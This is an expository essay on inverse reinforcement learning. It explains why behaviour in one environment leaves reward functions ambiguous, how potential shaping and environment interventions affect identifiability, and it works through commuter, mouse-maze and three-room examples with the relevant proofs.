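# Learning human preferences from behaviour: how far the learner may change the environment

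## Inferring preferences from behaviour, and why one environment is not enough

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means working out what someone wants from what they do. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a goal, written as numbers, and searches for behaviour that scores well. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the problem in the form that later work mostly follows. They thought IRL could help machines learn skills from experts and help scientists find out what a natural system is pursuing. Economists were already studying nearly the same problem, which they called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the two fields together in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

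The largest application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. To learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, a team fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Recommendations based on the model improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

Behaviour in one environment fits many different preferences, usually infinitely many. One response is to change the person's surroundings and watch again. What the learner can then prove depends on how much it can change the surroundings and what it assumes about people.

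### The parts of the problem

A commuter drives to work every morning. Her *environment* consists of the states she can be in (at home, on the motorway, on the river road, at the office), the actions open to her in each state, and the *dynamics*, which give the probability of each next state after each action. Roadworks change the dynamics because the same turn now leads to a different state.

The *reward function*, which is separate from the environment, represents what the commuter wants by assigning a number to each state or to each pair of a state and an action. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A *policy* specifies which action she takes in each state, or the probability of each action. A *demonstration* is one recorded run of her behaviour, such as the GPS trace of one morning. In IRL, the learner knows the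 environment, sees behaviour in it, and has to infer the reward function.

It also needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how preferences produce behaviour. The simplest is perfect optimality, which means the agent (whoever is acting, here the commuter) always does what brings the most discounted reward in the long run.

### When is a policy optimal?

For perfectly optimal agents Ng and Russell found an exact test, which Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate as their first theorem. Let R be the list of rewards, one per state. Let P_a be the table of transition probabilities for an agent who takes action a everywhere, and P_π the table for an agent who follows the policy π. Then π is optimal if and only if, for every action a and in every state,

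(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R equals R + γP_πR + γ²P_π²R + …, which gives the value of each state, meaning the total discounted reward the agent collects from that state if she follows π. Multiplying these values by P_π gives the expected value of the next state if she follows π now. Multiplying them by P_a gives the expected value of the next state if she takes action a once and then returns to π. The inequality therefore means that no single departure from π leads, on average, to a better next state. The reward of the current state drops out because she collects it whichever action she takes.

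Once the learner knows the environment and the policy, R is the only unknown, and the condition becomes a list of linear inequalities. The *consistent set* contains every reward function R that satisfies these inequalities and so would make the observed behaviour optimal.

This set can be very large. Suppose the commuter chooses at home between the motorway and the river road, and that both lead in one step to the office, where she stays. She takes the motorway. The inequalities then require only that the reward of the motorway be at least that of the river road. The reward of the office can take any value, because both roads lead there, so we can't tell from her choice whether she loves her job or dreads it.

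A constant reward is in the consistent set whatever the agent does. If every state has the same reward c, every state has the same value, c/(1 − γ), and the left side of the inequality is zero. Every route is then optimal for the agent, including the one she took. Amin and Singh point out that this is true in every environment, so no number of experiments can rule out a constant reward.

Early methods used a rule to choose one reward function from the many that fit the behaviour. Ng and Russell's rule picks the one under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty that favours few and small rewards. Much of the answer therefore comes from the rule and not from the agent. Amin and Singh tested the rule in simulated 10-by-10 mazes where one cell was worth 10, five cells were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The learner was given the agent's entire policy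 in a single maze. They tried 100 random mazes and a range of penalties, and even the best combination got at least one cell's reward wrong by more than 5. A learner that assigned 5 to every cell regardless of the agent's behaviour would have a largest error of exactly 5. The largest error over a hundred cells is a harsh measure, but this was the best result out of more than a thousand attempts.

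### Two kinds of ambiguity

Amin and Singh sort the reasons for this failure into two kinds, which call for quite different reactions.

*Representational unidentifiability* is ambiguity that no experiment can remove and that doesn't affect behaviour. Adding the same number to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change how an optimal agent acts in any environment. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) describe the same preferences on different scales. Amin and Singh prove that two reward functions produce the same optimal policies in all environments only if they differ in this way. They conclude that this ambiguity doesn't matter, since the learner can fix a convention, such as 0 for the worst state and 1 for the best.

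The paper puts the constant reward in the same category, although it fits less well there. No experiment can rule it out, yet a person who is indifferent to everything differs from a commuter who likes motorways. The paper therefore exempts the learner from this case. The learner succeeds if it recovers the reward function, up to unit and zero point, whenever the true one is not constant. This seems fair, since an agent that is indifferent to every outcome may do anything, including behave exactly like one that has preferences.

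*Experimental unidentifiability* is ambiguity that remains because the environments tried so far do not separate two reward functions. Amin and Singh illustrate it with a small maze. From every starting cell, the agent walks by a shortest path to a cell marked x and stays there. It may value only x, or it may also value another cell, y, somewhat less, and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x allows. Both explanations predict the same steps from every cell, so watching the agent in this maze for longer cannot distinguish them.

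Moving the walls gives the learner new information. In a second maze, the agent's path shows that y is rewarding. In a third, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which lets the learner compare the two rewards. Suppose the agent stays where it arrives and no other cell affects its reward. If it prefers reaching y in 4 steps to reaching x in 11, the reward of y must be at least γ⁷ times the reward of x, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.8, as in Amin and Singh's simulations, y must be worth at least about a fifth of x.

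The commuter's feelings about her job come to light in the same way. Let a traffic jam change the dynamics, so that at each step on the motorway she has only an even chance of getting through to the office, and let γ be 0.9. If she still takes the motorway, a little algebra gives

R(motorway) ≥ 0.55 R(river road) + 0.45 R(office)

and if she switches to the river road, the inequality turns round. The reward of the office now appears, because the jam has made the two roads differ in how soon they get her there.

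### Agents who do not always choose the best

Real commuters take the motorway on some days and the river road on others. A perfectly optimal agent has, apart from ties, one best action in each state, so a model of such an agent cannot account for the variation. Both economists and computer scientists therefore mostly work with the *softmax agent*, who chooses better actions more often, with probabilities that grow exponentially with their value:

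π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/σ)

Here Q(s,a) is the reward for action a in state s plus the discounted value of what follows, and σ measures the noise. The agent's choices become optimal as σ shrinks towards zero and almost random as it grows.

Economists and IRL researchers explain the same formula differently. Economists assume that the commuter chooses the best action every morning, but that her choice depends partly on things the observer cannot see, such as a craving for the bakery on the river road. Most of the IRL literature assumes instead that she gets a bonus for keeping her choices varied. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that when the noise levels match, both accounts give each action the same probability, so no record of states and actions can show which is right.

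The learner can infer more from softmax choices than from optimal ones. If the commuter takes the motorway three mornings out of four, the difference in value between the roads is σ times the logarithm of 3, or about 1.1σ, whereas an optimal agent's choices would reveal only which road is better. The learner can also rule out a constant reward, because it would make a softmax agent take every action equally often, and the commuter does not. If the learner knows σ, the unit of reward is fixed too. All of this extra information is only as reliable as the behavioural model. It is also uncertain whether people keep to any such rule when their surroundings change.

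### Potential shaping

Even with a softmax agent and unlimited data, one large ambiguity is left. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, asked which changes to a reward function leave the optimal policy alone. Besides rescaling, they found *potential shaping*. Choose any function h that assigns a number to each state, and replace r by

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[h(s')] − h(s)

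where s' is the next state and E is the average over where action a may lead. The agent gets an advance of h on the way into a state and pays it back on the way out.

To see that behaviour does not change, suppose that the value V(s) of each state falls by exactly h(s). Then

Q'(s,a) = r'(s,a) + γE[V(s') − h(s')] = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − h(s) = Q(s,a) − h(s)

exp((Q(s,a) − h(s))/σ) / Σ_b exp((Q(s,b) − h(s))/σ) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/σ)

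In the first line, all actions in a state lose the same amount, so the state's value falls by that amount too, which confirms the supposition. In the second line that amount cancels, so the choice probabilities do not change.

Under other dynamics the cancellation fails. The numbers r'(s,a) stay as they are, but the average in them belongs to the old dynamics. With Ẽ for the average under the new dynamics,

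r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + γẼ[h(s')] − h(s) + γ(E[h(s')] − Ẽ[h(s')])

Everything before the last term is harmless shaping in the new environment. But the last term usually differs between actions, so it can change which action is chosen.

In the commuter example, suppose γ is 0.9 and h is 2 on the motorway and 0 elsewhere. The shaped reward then adds a bonus of 1.8 for turning towards the motorway and a penalty of 2 for driving along it. The penalty comes one step later, so it counts as 1.8, and the two cancel. Suppose also that being on the river road is worth 1 more to her than being on the motorway. She then takes the river road under both r and r'. If the police start diverting half of the cars bound for the motorway onto the river road, choosing the river road is still better for her, by 0.45. But an agent with the shaped reward always receives the bonus of 1.8 and incurs the penalty only half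 of the time. This gives it an average gain of 0.9, which outweighs the 0.45, so it heads for the motorway.

Part of the problem is how the learner stores rewards. If it recorded a reward for each transition (state, action and next state), it could store the terms γh(s') − h(s) separately for each next state, and they would cancel under any dynamics. Most IRL methods instead store one number per state and action, and that number already depends on the old dynamics.

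Potential shaping accounts for all of the remaining ambiguity, according to a theorem that Kang traces to the economists Magnac and Thesmar. Under given dynamics, two reward functions lead to the same softmax policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping, so more data from the same environment cannot tell them apart. If the learner may assume that rewards depend on the state but not the action, then under certain dynamics it can determine the reward function up to an additive constant. But this is an assumption about the person, and behaviour in one environment may not confirm it.

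Rawat and Rust illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which σ is 1 and the learned reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward reproduces her behaviour perfectly. It amounts to the theory that she likes doing whatever she does, and it is a shaped version of her true reward, with her own value function as h. By the same algebra, an agent with this reward follows the same policy under any dynamics. If the motorway is closed, the agent will still turn towards it as often as before. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that IRL that may choose freely among such log-probability rewards is equivalent to behavioural cloning, which copies the agent's actions without any theory of what they are for.

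### How much the learner sees

So far the learner has known the agent's full policy, meaning what she does or would do in every state. Amin and Singh call this the policy observation setting and say it is often too strong an assumption. In their trajectory observation setting, the learner gets only demonstrations. Ten GPS traces show what the commuter does at the junctions along her route, but not what she would do at junctions she never reaches. The consistent set must then include every reward function that fits some way of filling in the missing choices, so it is at least as large as before.

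With a softmax agent, the learner also faces sampling error, because it has to estimate the agent's action probabilities from counts. More data reduces this error. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, the squared error of the weights shrinks in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. Their measure counts only errors in the weights that would change the agent's behaviour.

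Some changes to the reward leave the agent's policy the same, so no number of demonstrations under the same dynamics can distinguish the true reward from the changed one. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe these changes as directions of zero curvature and name two sources: potential shaping, and changes to the reward in states that the agent cannot reach, such as a street behind a locked gate.

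*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared demonstrations with three other kinds of feedback: a choice between two recorded runs, a correction of a run, and an emergency stop. With five queries of each kind, demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards the most. With unlimited queries, choices between runs did better than the other three. But in a single environment, some ambiguity about the reward remained even with unlimited feedback.

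### Grades of access

*Interventional access* is the learner's power to change the agent's environment or incentives and observe what the agent then does. It comes in grades.

In the strongest case, the learner can build any environment on the given states and actions. For example, it could make one turn of the wheel put the commuter at her desk and another send her to her desk or her bed with equal probability. Amin and Singh call such a learner the omnipotent experimenter and show that it can recover the whole reward function, up to unit and zero point, in a small number of experiments. They also call it unrealistic to assume a learner has this much influence over anyone's surroundings.

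More often, the learner must choose from a fixed set of environments. An experimenter who can put up walls in a maze can make a corner hard to reach, but cannot make one step carry the agent from the bottom of the maze to the top. Villin and colleagues let their learner choose from a finite list of dynamics. They give the example of a robotics laboratory, where changing an object's mass or friction is easy but every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. In *CRED* (2026), a robot picks an environment, generates two possible runs in it and asks a person which one she prefers. The set of environments can be large because she never has to act in them, but the robot learns what she says she prefers, not what she would do. There are exact conditions for how much two environments in the set must differ to distinguish all the rewards in question.

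In a weaker grade of intervention, the learner can change only incentives, as when a city puts a toll on the motorway but leaves the roads as they are. Tolls help to fix the unit, since they show how much of something else the commuter will give up for a known sum. They do not resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping. If the toll adds b(s,a) to her reward, then r' + b is a shaped version of r + b, with the same h, so the two predict the same behaviour at every level of the toll. Trying more tolls therefore cannot distinguish r from r'. Someone who only wants to predict how people will respond to a toll, with the dynamics unchanged, does not need to distinguish them.

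At the lowest level of access, the learner cannot change the environment and works from records. Rawat and Rust call experiments with subjects a "luxury", and most economic data come without them. Their example is Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has hardly varied it. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car owners want from their behaviour under the existing tax, then computed what would happen under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. This case is less straightforward than the toll because their model lets the car market settle into a new equilibrium, so the results depend heavily on the assumptions behind the estimate.

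### Why it matters for a system that acts

Whether an ambiguity does any harm depends on what the learned reward is for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) lists the changes to the reward that make no difference to each kind of data and each use. A learned reward is mainly used to compute a policy. If the policy will run under the same dynamics in which the learner watched the person, potential shaping is harmless, so a recommendation system for an unchanged road network could do very well even if shaping had badly distorted its learned reward. Good recommendations are therefore weak evidence that the system has learned what travellers want.

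But the usual reason to learn a reward, and not simply to copy the behaviour, is *transfer*: using a reward function learned in some environments to predict or choose behaviour in others. Larian and colleagues have in mind a service robot that must do the same task in buildings with different layouts, different limits on its movements and different safety conditions. Villin and colleagues put a number on the risk. For each dynamics P, they take the best result that the person's true reward allows and subtract the result, by that same true reward, of the policy computed from the learned one:

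loss(r, P) = V*_P(r_true) − V_P(r_true; policy computed from r under P)

The transfer error is the largest such loss over all the dynamics on the list. Potential shaping adds nothing to the loss under the dynamics where the learner collected its data, but it may add a lot under other dynamics.

Suppose the robot's learned reward includes a bonus for entering a corridor and an equal penalty for leaving it. In the first building, every run that entered the corridor also left it. In the next building, the corridor is a dead end where the robot can stop, so it goes in and stays there to keep the bonus. Its makers could not have found the fault by testing the learned reward against the original demonstrations, which it fits exactly as well as the true reward does.

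## What a learner could prove if it could build any environment

Amin and Singh's omnipotent experimenter can choose any dynamics for a fixed set of states and actions, and it sees the agent's whole policy in every environment it builds. They prove that it can recover the reward function, and the proof is a procedure simple enough to follow by hand.

Suppose a mouse lives in a square grid of 16 cells, and the learner wants to know how much the mouse values each cell. As before, the worst cell counts as 0 and the best as 1. The procedure uses only two actions. If the mouse has more, the learner gives each extra action the same effect as one of these two.

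### Finding the best and the worst state

The learner first divides the cells into eight pairs. In every cell, one action keeps the mouse where it is and the other moves it to the partner cell. The mouse can therefore stay forever in whichever cell of the pair it prefers. If it stays in cell 3 when it could have moved to cell 8, then R(3) is at least R(8), whatever the discount factor.

One environment settles eight such comparisons and leaves eight candidates for the best cell. The learner pairs up the winners in a second environment, which leaves four, then two, then one. That takes four environments, since 16 is 2 to the power of 4. The same knockout, with the losers going through, finds the worst cell in another four. (A thriftier learner could run both knockouts in the same four environments, because after the first round the winners and the losers are different cells.)

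### Measuring the other states against a gamble

The other 14 cells lie somewhere in between. The learner now makes the best and the worst cell impossible to leave. In every other cell s, one action keeps the mouse there, and the other sends it to the worst cell with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the mouse keeps to its choice, its total discounted reward is

stay: R(s) + γR(s)/(1 − γ)

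gamble: R(s) + γ[αR_min + (1 − α)R_max]/(1 − γ)

The two lines differ only in whether R(s) or the bracket is multiplied by γ/(1 − γ), so the mouse gambles only if the bracket is at least R(s). If the worst cell has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, the bracket equals 1 − α, the chance of reaching the best cell. R(s) is therefore at least 1 − α if the mouse stays, and at most 1 − α if it gambles.

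The learner starts with even odds and then changes them, each time halving the range in which the reward can lie. For a cell whose true reward is 0.3, the search runs as follows:

| Environment | Chance of the best cell | What the mouse does | Range left for the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | gambles | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | stays | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | gambles | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | gambles | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
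| 5 | 0.2813 | stays | 0.2813 to 0.3125 |
| 6 | 0.2969 | stays | 0.2969 to 0.3125 |
| 7 | 0.3047 | gambles | 0.2969 to 0.3047 |

After seven environments, the range is 1/128 wide, or about 0.008, so any number in it is within 0.01 of the true value. The learner uses the same seven environments to run a separate search for each of the other 13 cells, setting the odds separately for each one.

For 16 states and an accuracy ε of 0.01, the learner therefore needs at most 4 + 4 + 7 = 15 environments. For d states, it needs log₂ d to find the best state, log₂ d to find the worst and log₂(1/ε) for the searches, each rounded up. Amin and Singh write this as O(log(d/ε)), meaning the number of environments grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of d/ε. Doubling the number of states adds two environments, and halving ε adds one. A grid of 1,024 states would need at most 27 at the same accuracy.

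The learner can then compute a good policy for any other environment with the same states. If every learned reward is within ε of the true reward, any policy's total under the learned rewards is within ε/(1 − γ) of its true total. The policy that looks best to the learner therefore falls short of the true optimum by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). When ε is 0.01, this is 2 percent of the difference in total reward between staying in the best cell forever and staying in the worst cell forever.

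### How many observations fifteen environments take

In each of the 15 environments, the learner sees what the mouse would do in every cell. A single demonstration shows only what the mouse does from one starting cell. It either stays there or moves once and then stays, which settles one comparison. Finding the best of 16 cells takes 15 comparisons, finding the worst takes another 15, and the searches take 14 × 7 = 98. The learner would therefore need 128 demonstrations, and it would have to be able to start the mouse in any cell. With 1,024 cells, it would need 9,200 demonstrations in its 27 environments. The number of environments grows with the logarithm of the number of states, while the number of demonstrations grows roughly in proportion to the number of states.

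The learner in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) searches by changing the agent's incentives, and needs to know only how often the agent visits each state, not its full policy. But in the proof, the agent still starts in a state drawn at random from nearly all the states, so the learner has to see what happens from each of these.

### The standard gamble

The search for the right odds follows a method, often called the standard gamble, that Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. It measures how strongly a person prefers one thing to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains it with three holidays. You like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If you are indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery that gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam,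 then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on the preference scale. Somebody still has to choose the numbers for the two ends of the scale, which is the same freedom as in Amin and Singh's theorem.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also worked out which preferences such a scale can represent. One of their conditions, Independence, implies that a prize two lotteries give with the same probability should not affect the choice between them. Amin and Singh's agent meets this condition because it is assumed to maximise expected reward, but many people do not. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with 33 chances in 100 of $2,500, 66 of $2,400 and one of nothing. Yet they also prefer 33 chances in 100 of $2,500 to 34 chances in 100 of $2,400. Amin and Singh's procedure always compares a certain outcome with a gamble, so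 an agent that especially likes certainty would make the middling states look better than they are.

Most philosophers treat a preference as a judgement, and a person can make judgements about options that nobody could give her. Decision theorists rely heavily on this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires preferences over every mixture of any two lotteries, and Leonard Savage's 1954 theory requires preferences over every way of attaching outcomes to states of the world. One of Savage's options gives you a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains, which nobody could choose to do. Amin and Singh's learner can't use judgements about impossible options, because it learns only from behaviour. It has to build every gamble and put the agent inside.

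### What the proof takes for granted

The theorem has four premises:

- The learner can build any dynamics on the given states.
- Each state keeps its meaning and its reward from one environment to the next.
- The agent behaves optimally at once in each new environment.
- The learner sees the whole policy.

Whether an agent adapts at once is a question of psychology, and whether the learner sees the whole policy depends largely on how many demonstrations it can collect. Whether anyone can build the environments, and whether the states stay the same when someone does, varies widely from case to case.

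### Can anyone build the environments?

Amin and Singh's proof requires that the learner be able to build any environment, but they think such arbitrary influence over an agent's surroundings is unrealistic. In their introduction, they do call it reasonable, in many of their motivating examples, to assume that the learner can choose the environments. A psychologist decides how to lay out a mouse's maze, and one can ask a driver to cross several kinds of terrain. This is consistent with their doubt, because someone who can choose among environments usually cannot build every environment. In a 2017 follow-up, Amin, Jiang and Singh call the free choice of tasks a strong assumption.

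By placing walls around a mouse, the learner can do part of what the proof requires. Walls can divide the grid of 16 cells into eight boxes of two neighbouring cells, which is the first environment of the knockout. In the next round, the two winners may lie in opposite corners, six steps apart. Suppose the cells in between are worth nothing and γ is 0.8. The mouse will then leave its corner only if the other is worth more than about three times as much, so staying doesn't show which of the two it prefers. The corridors between different pairs may also interfere with each other. Fixed walls can't offer the mouse a gamble, but an experimenter could install a lever and carry the mouse to one cell or the other according to the roll of a die. If the mouse doesn't mind being picked up, this would come close to arbitrary dynamics.

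A driver's surroundings are easy to vary but hard to control. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) count a different car, place or time of day as a different environment, and they say that moving an object or adding an obstacle takes little effort. They acknowledge that building new environments can be laborious, so they let the learner choose from a small set that its users extend as they go. None of these changes lets the learner set the probability that a single turn of the wheel puts the driver at home or in a ditch.

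In a simulator, a programmer could do even that. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) consider it more natural to let a person drive in a simulator for a while than to ask her for the right action in a series of snapshots. Their method would let the learner choose the dynamics, but in their experiments, which use simulated agents on small grids, it chooses only where the agent starts. The marketer in Amin and Singh's example, who studies visitors to a website, may come closer to omnipotence, since a link can lead to any page or to one drawn at random.

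Researchers could not build these environments for someone choosing a career. If the 16 states were occupations, the first environment would let a nurse become an accountant overnight, or an accountant become a nurse, and keep the new job for life. In a later one, a librarian would have to choose permanently between staying at the library and taking a gamble between the best job and the worst. A government can change some of the odds slightly through tuition fees or entry requirements, but researchers could not make the other changes and should not want to. Even if the learner could build every environment, it could not start the same person in all 16 occupations, so it would not observe most of her policy.

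In medicine, the dynamics are the chances of recovery under each treatment, which depend on the patient's body and the drugs that exist. A doctor can decide which treatments to offer but not what they do. If death is the worst state, every gamble in the procedure has death as one of its two possible outcomes, and no doctor may gamble with a patient's life to measure her preferences. The doctor could describe the gamble and ask the patient which option she would take. But the learner would then be relying on what she says about an imaginary choice, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's method allows, instead of learning from what she does.

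A very bad worst state also makes the other states harder to tell apart. With death at 0, most of the states that a patient cares to compare may lie close to 1, and an accuracy of 0.01 could miss every difference between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the many people who believe no chance of dying, however small, is worth taking for $10 would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. To measure preferences to within a millionth of the scale, the omnipotent experimenter would need 20 environments for the search instead of seven. That is a small number in theory, but the last of them would have to offer gambles whose odds differ by about one in a million.

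### Do the states stay the same?

Being able to build the environment is of little use if doing so changes how much the person values its states. In a driving simulator, for example, a programmer can set any probability of skidding into a river, but the driver knows the river isn't real. The learner may then infer quite accurately how much she minds skidding into a simulated river, rather than a real one.

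The problem is harder to notice on real terrain. As *CRED* points out, the same path may cross different terrain when the environment changes. Suppose the learner's states are positions on a map. If it replaces gravel with mud at one position, the state stays the same but its reward falls. The learner then combines inequalities about gravel with inequalities about mud as if both constrained the same reward. If no reward function satisfies them all, the learner finds out that something is wrong, but a wrong reward function might satisfy them all, in which case the error goes unnoticed.

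The procedure has one limited check against this sort of error. It runs every comparison in the knockout twice, starting the mouse once in each cell of the pair. According to the model, a mouse with a preference stays in one cell and leaves the other. If it stays in both, it either has no preference or dislikes moving, and a dislike of moving breaks the assumption that rewards depend only on the state. But the check would miss a distortion that affects the same cell in the same way whichever cell the mouse starts in.

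One remedy is to describe the states more fully, so that a muddy crossing and a gravel crossing count as two states. *CRED* instead lets the description of a path depend on the environment, and only the weights that the person gives to features such as terrain must stay fixed. Amin and colleagues split the reward into a known part that belongs to the task and an unknown part that the person brings to every task. A driver earns the known part for parking successfully. The unknown part includes her courtesy to pedestrians and other drivers, which must be the same whether she is parking or driving to work. A state's total reward may then change from task to task, as long as the learner knows by how much.

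Philosophers have discussed much the same remedy. John Broome argues that if the context of a choice changes how someone sees an option, the description of the option should include the change. If the description of every state included the whole environment, the premise would be true, because no state's reward would ever change. But no two environments would have a state in common, so the learner could infer nothing about rewards in one from behaviour in another. At some point, then, the learner has to assume that a state in the new environment is the same as a state in the old one in everything the agent cares about. Savage needed a similar axiom, which requires people to rank outcomes in the same order whatever the state of the world.

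For the mouse the assumption seems fairly safe, since a food pellet is presumably as good behind one wall as behind another. The assumption fits careers badly, because a surgeon's salary and standing depend partly on how hard it is to become a surgeon. If anyone could become one overnight, the job would no longer offer the same salary and standing. The dynamics here help to produce the reward, so the learner cannot change the dynamics without also changing the reward.

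Medical treatment raises a similar problem. In the formal model, an hour on a cancer ward has the same reward whether the patient is recovering or will never leave, and only the later rewards differ. But a real patient may find the hour itself worse if she will never leave. If so, the ward has no single reward for the learner to find. The same problem would arise in every state except the best and the worst, because the procedure makes the agent choose in each of them between staying for ever and taking a gamble.

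These cases suggest that learners tend to have less control over an environment when its states matter more to the people in it. They have the most control over simulators and websites, and the least over careers and treatments.

### What the theorem establishes without an omnipotent learner

A learner that cannot build every environment cannot carry out the theorem's procedure, but the theorem still shows that enough experiments could, in principle, remove all experimental unidentifiability, as long as rewards depend only on the state and stay the same across environments. If a learner with ten mazes cannot distinguish two such reward functions, some other environment would separate them, even if nobody can build it.

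Parts of the proof also hold on their own, because each comparison yields an inequality that does not depend on the others. A psychologist who can offer a mouse a real gamble in only three of the 16 cells can still place those three between the two prizes, provided that the mouse stays wherever it lands. Any two cells that the mouse values differently can serve as the ends of the scale, not just the best and the worst, although cells outside that range can only be identified as better or worse than both.

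The small number of environments depends on testing all the states at once, with freely chosen odds for each, so it does not carry over in the same way to a restricted learner. Even after such a learner has tried every environment available to it, many reward functions may still fit everything it has seen. The theorem does not show how many will remain, or which restricted sets of environments would work as well as the full set.

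Decision theorists have partly managed to do without impossible options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Richard Bradley added some structure to the set of options and obtained a result similar to Savage's without requiring preferences over every combination of states and outcomes. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu obtained essentially Savage's result and needed only two options that, like the wet stroll, have the same outcome whatever happens. Amin and Singh's search for the odds also has two fixed points, the best and the worst cell, which the mouse can never leave.

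## Which partial changes to an environment are enough

Most learners can change only a few things in an environment. With a softmax agent, one extra environment may be enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward function up to an additive constant. The omnipotent experimenter needed up to 15 environments for a grid of 16 cells, but its mouse was optimal. A softmax mouse reveals more in each environment if the learner knows the noise σ.

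### The condition on two environments

Cao and colleagues start with a single environment and a learner who knows the agent's whole policy. The learner can choose any value v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward function then gives the agent both those values and the observed policy:

r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]

With n states and m actions, the learner has nm rewards to find, but the policy gives only n(m − 1) independent numbers because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves n unknowns, one for each state, which is why v is free. Changing v is potential shaping. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods in effect give every state the same v, which amounts to assuming that the agent ignores the future.

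Now let the agent act in a second environment with the same rewards. A wrong reward function fits both policies only if it is a shaped version of the true one under both dynamics. It therefore needs a shaping function h for the first environment and another, g, for the second, such that

γ₁E₁[h(s')] − h(s) = γ₂E₂[g(s')] − g(s) for every state s and action a

Constant functions always solve this equation, and they only add the same number to every reward. Cao and colleagues call two environments *value-distinguishing* if there are no other solutions. They prove that the learner can then determine the reward function up to a constant, provided that some reward function fits both policies. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the same condition in terms of shaping. The learner fails if one shaping in the first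 environment and another in the second lead to the same rewards.

It is hard to tell from this definition whether two actual environments pass. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a calculation. With P¹_a and P²_a for the transition tables of action a in the two environments, the learner succeeds if and only if

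rank of [ I − γ₁P¹_a , I − γ₂P²_a ], stacked over all actions a, = 2n − 1

The big table has 2n columns, n for h and n for g. Its rank is the number of columns minus the number of independent solutions to the equation above. Since the constants always provide one solution, the rank is at most 2n − 1. If the rank is lower, some other reward function also fits both policies.

Random environments pass easily. Rolland and colleagues ran 100 random trials with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was 35 every time, as required. A grid of 100 cells also passed when the agent's moves went astray with a probability of 0.2 in one environment and 0.4 in the other. But random dynamics differ everywhere and the change in the grid affects every cell, whereas an experimenter often changes only one thing.

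### Three rooms and a sticking door

A mouse lives in three rooms, A, B and C, and in each it can stay or go. Going leads from A to B, from B to A and from C to A, so a mouse that leaves C cannot return. Let γ be 0.9 and σ be 1, and let rewards depend on both the room and the action. In the second environment, the door out of A sticks, so half of the attempts to leave A fail.

For staying, the equation says that −0.1h(s) = −0.1g(s), so h and g are the same function. The doors out of B and C work as before, so their equations then hold automatically. For the door out of A, the equation says that

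0.9h(B) − h(A) = 0.45h(A) + 0.45h(B) − h(A)

which gives h(A) = h(B). Nothing ties h(C) to the other two. The rank is 4, and the learner needs 5. A simple count would not have revealed the problem, because the two policies supply six numbers and there are only five unknowns, leaving aside the constant. But once the learner knows the first policy, all three numbers from the second depend on a single remaining unknown, the difference between h(A) and h(B), so they reveal nothing about h(C).

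Suppose the mouse has no preferences, so all its rewards are 0. It then goes half of the time in every room, in both environments. If the learner takes h(C) = 10 and h(A) = h(B) = 0, it can infer a reward of −1 for staying in C, −10 for leaving it and 0 for everything else. Staying in C for ever would give a total discounted reward of −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −10, the same as leaving at once. A mouse with these rewards would behave exactly like the real one in both environments.

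If the door out of C also sticks, so that half of the attempts to leave fail, the real mouse still tries to leave half of the time. A mouse with the learned rewards would lose 10 on every attempt, including failed ones, and would try only about 12 percent of the time. The learner's prediction would also be wrong for a mouse with preferences, because the error in C no longer cancels once C's door works differently.

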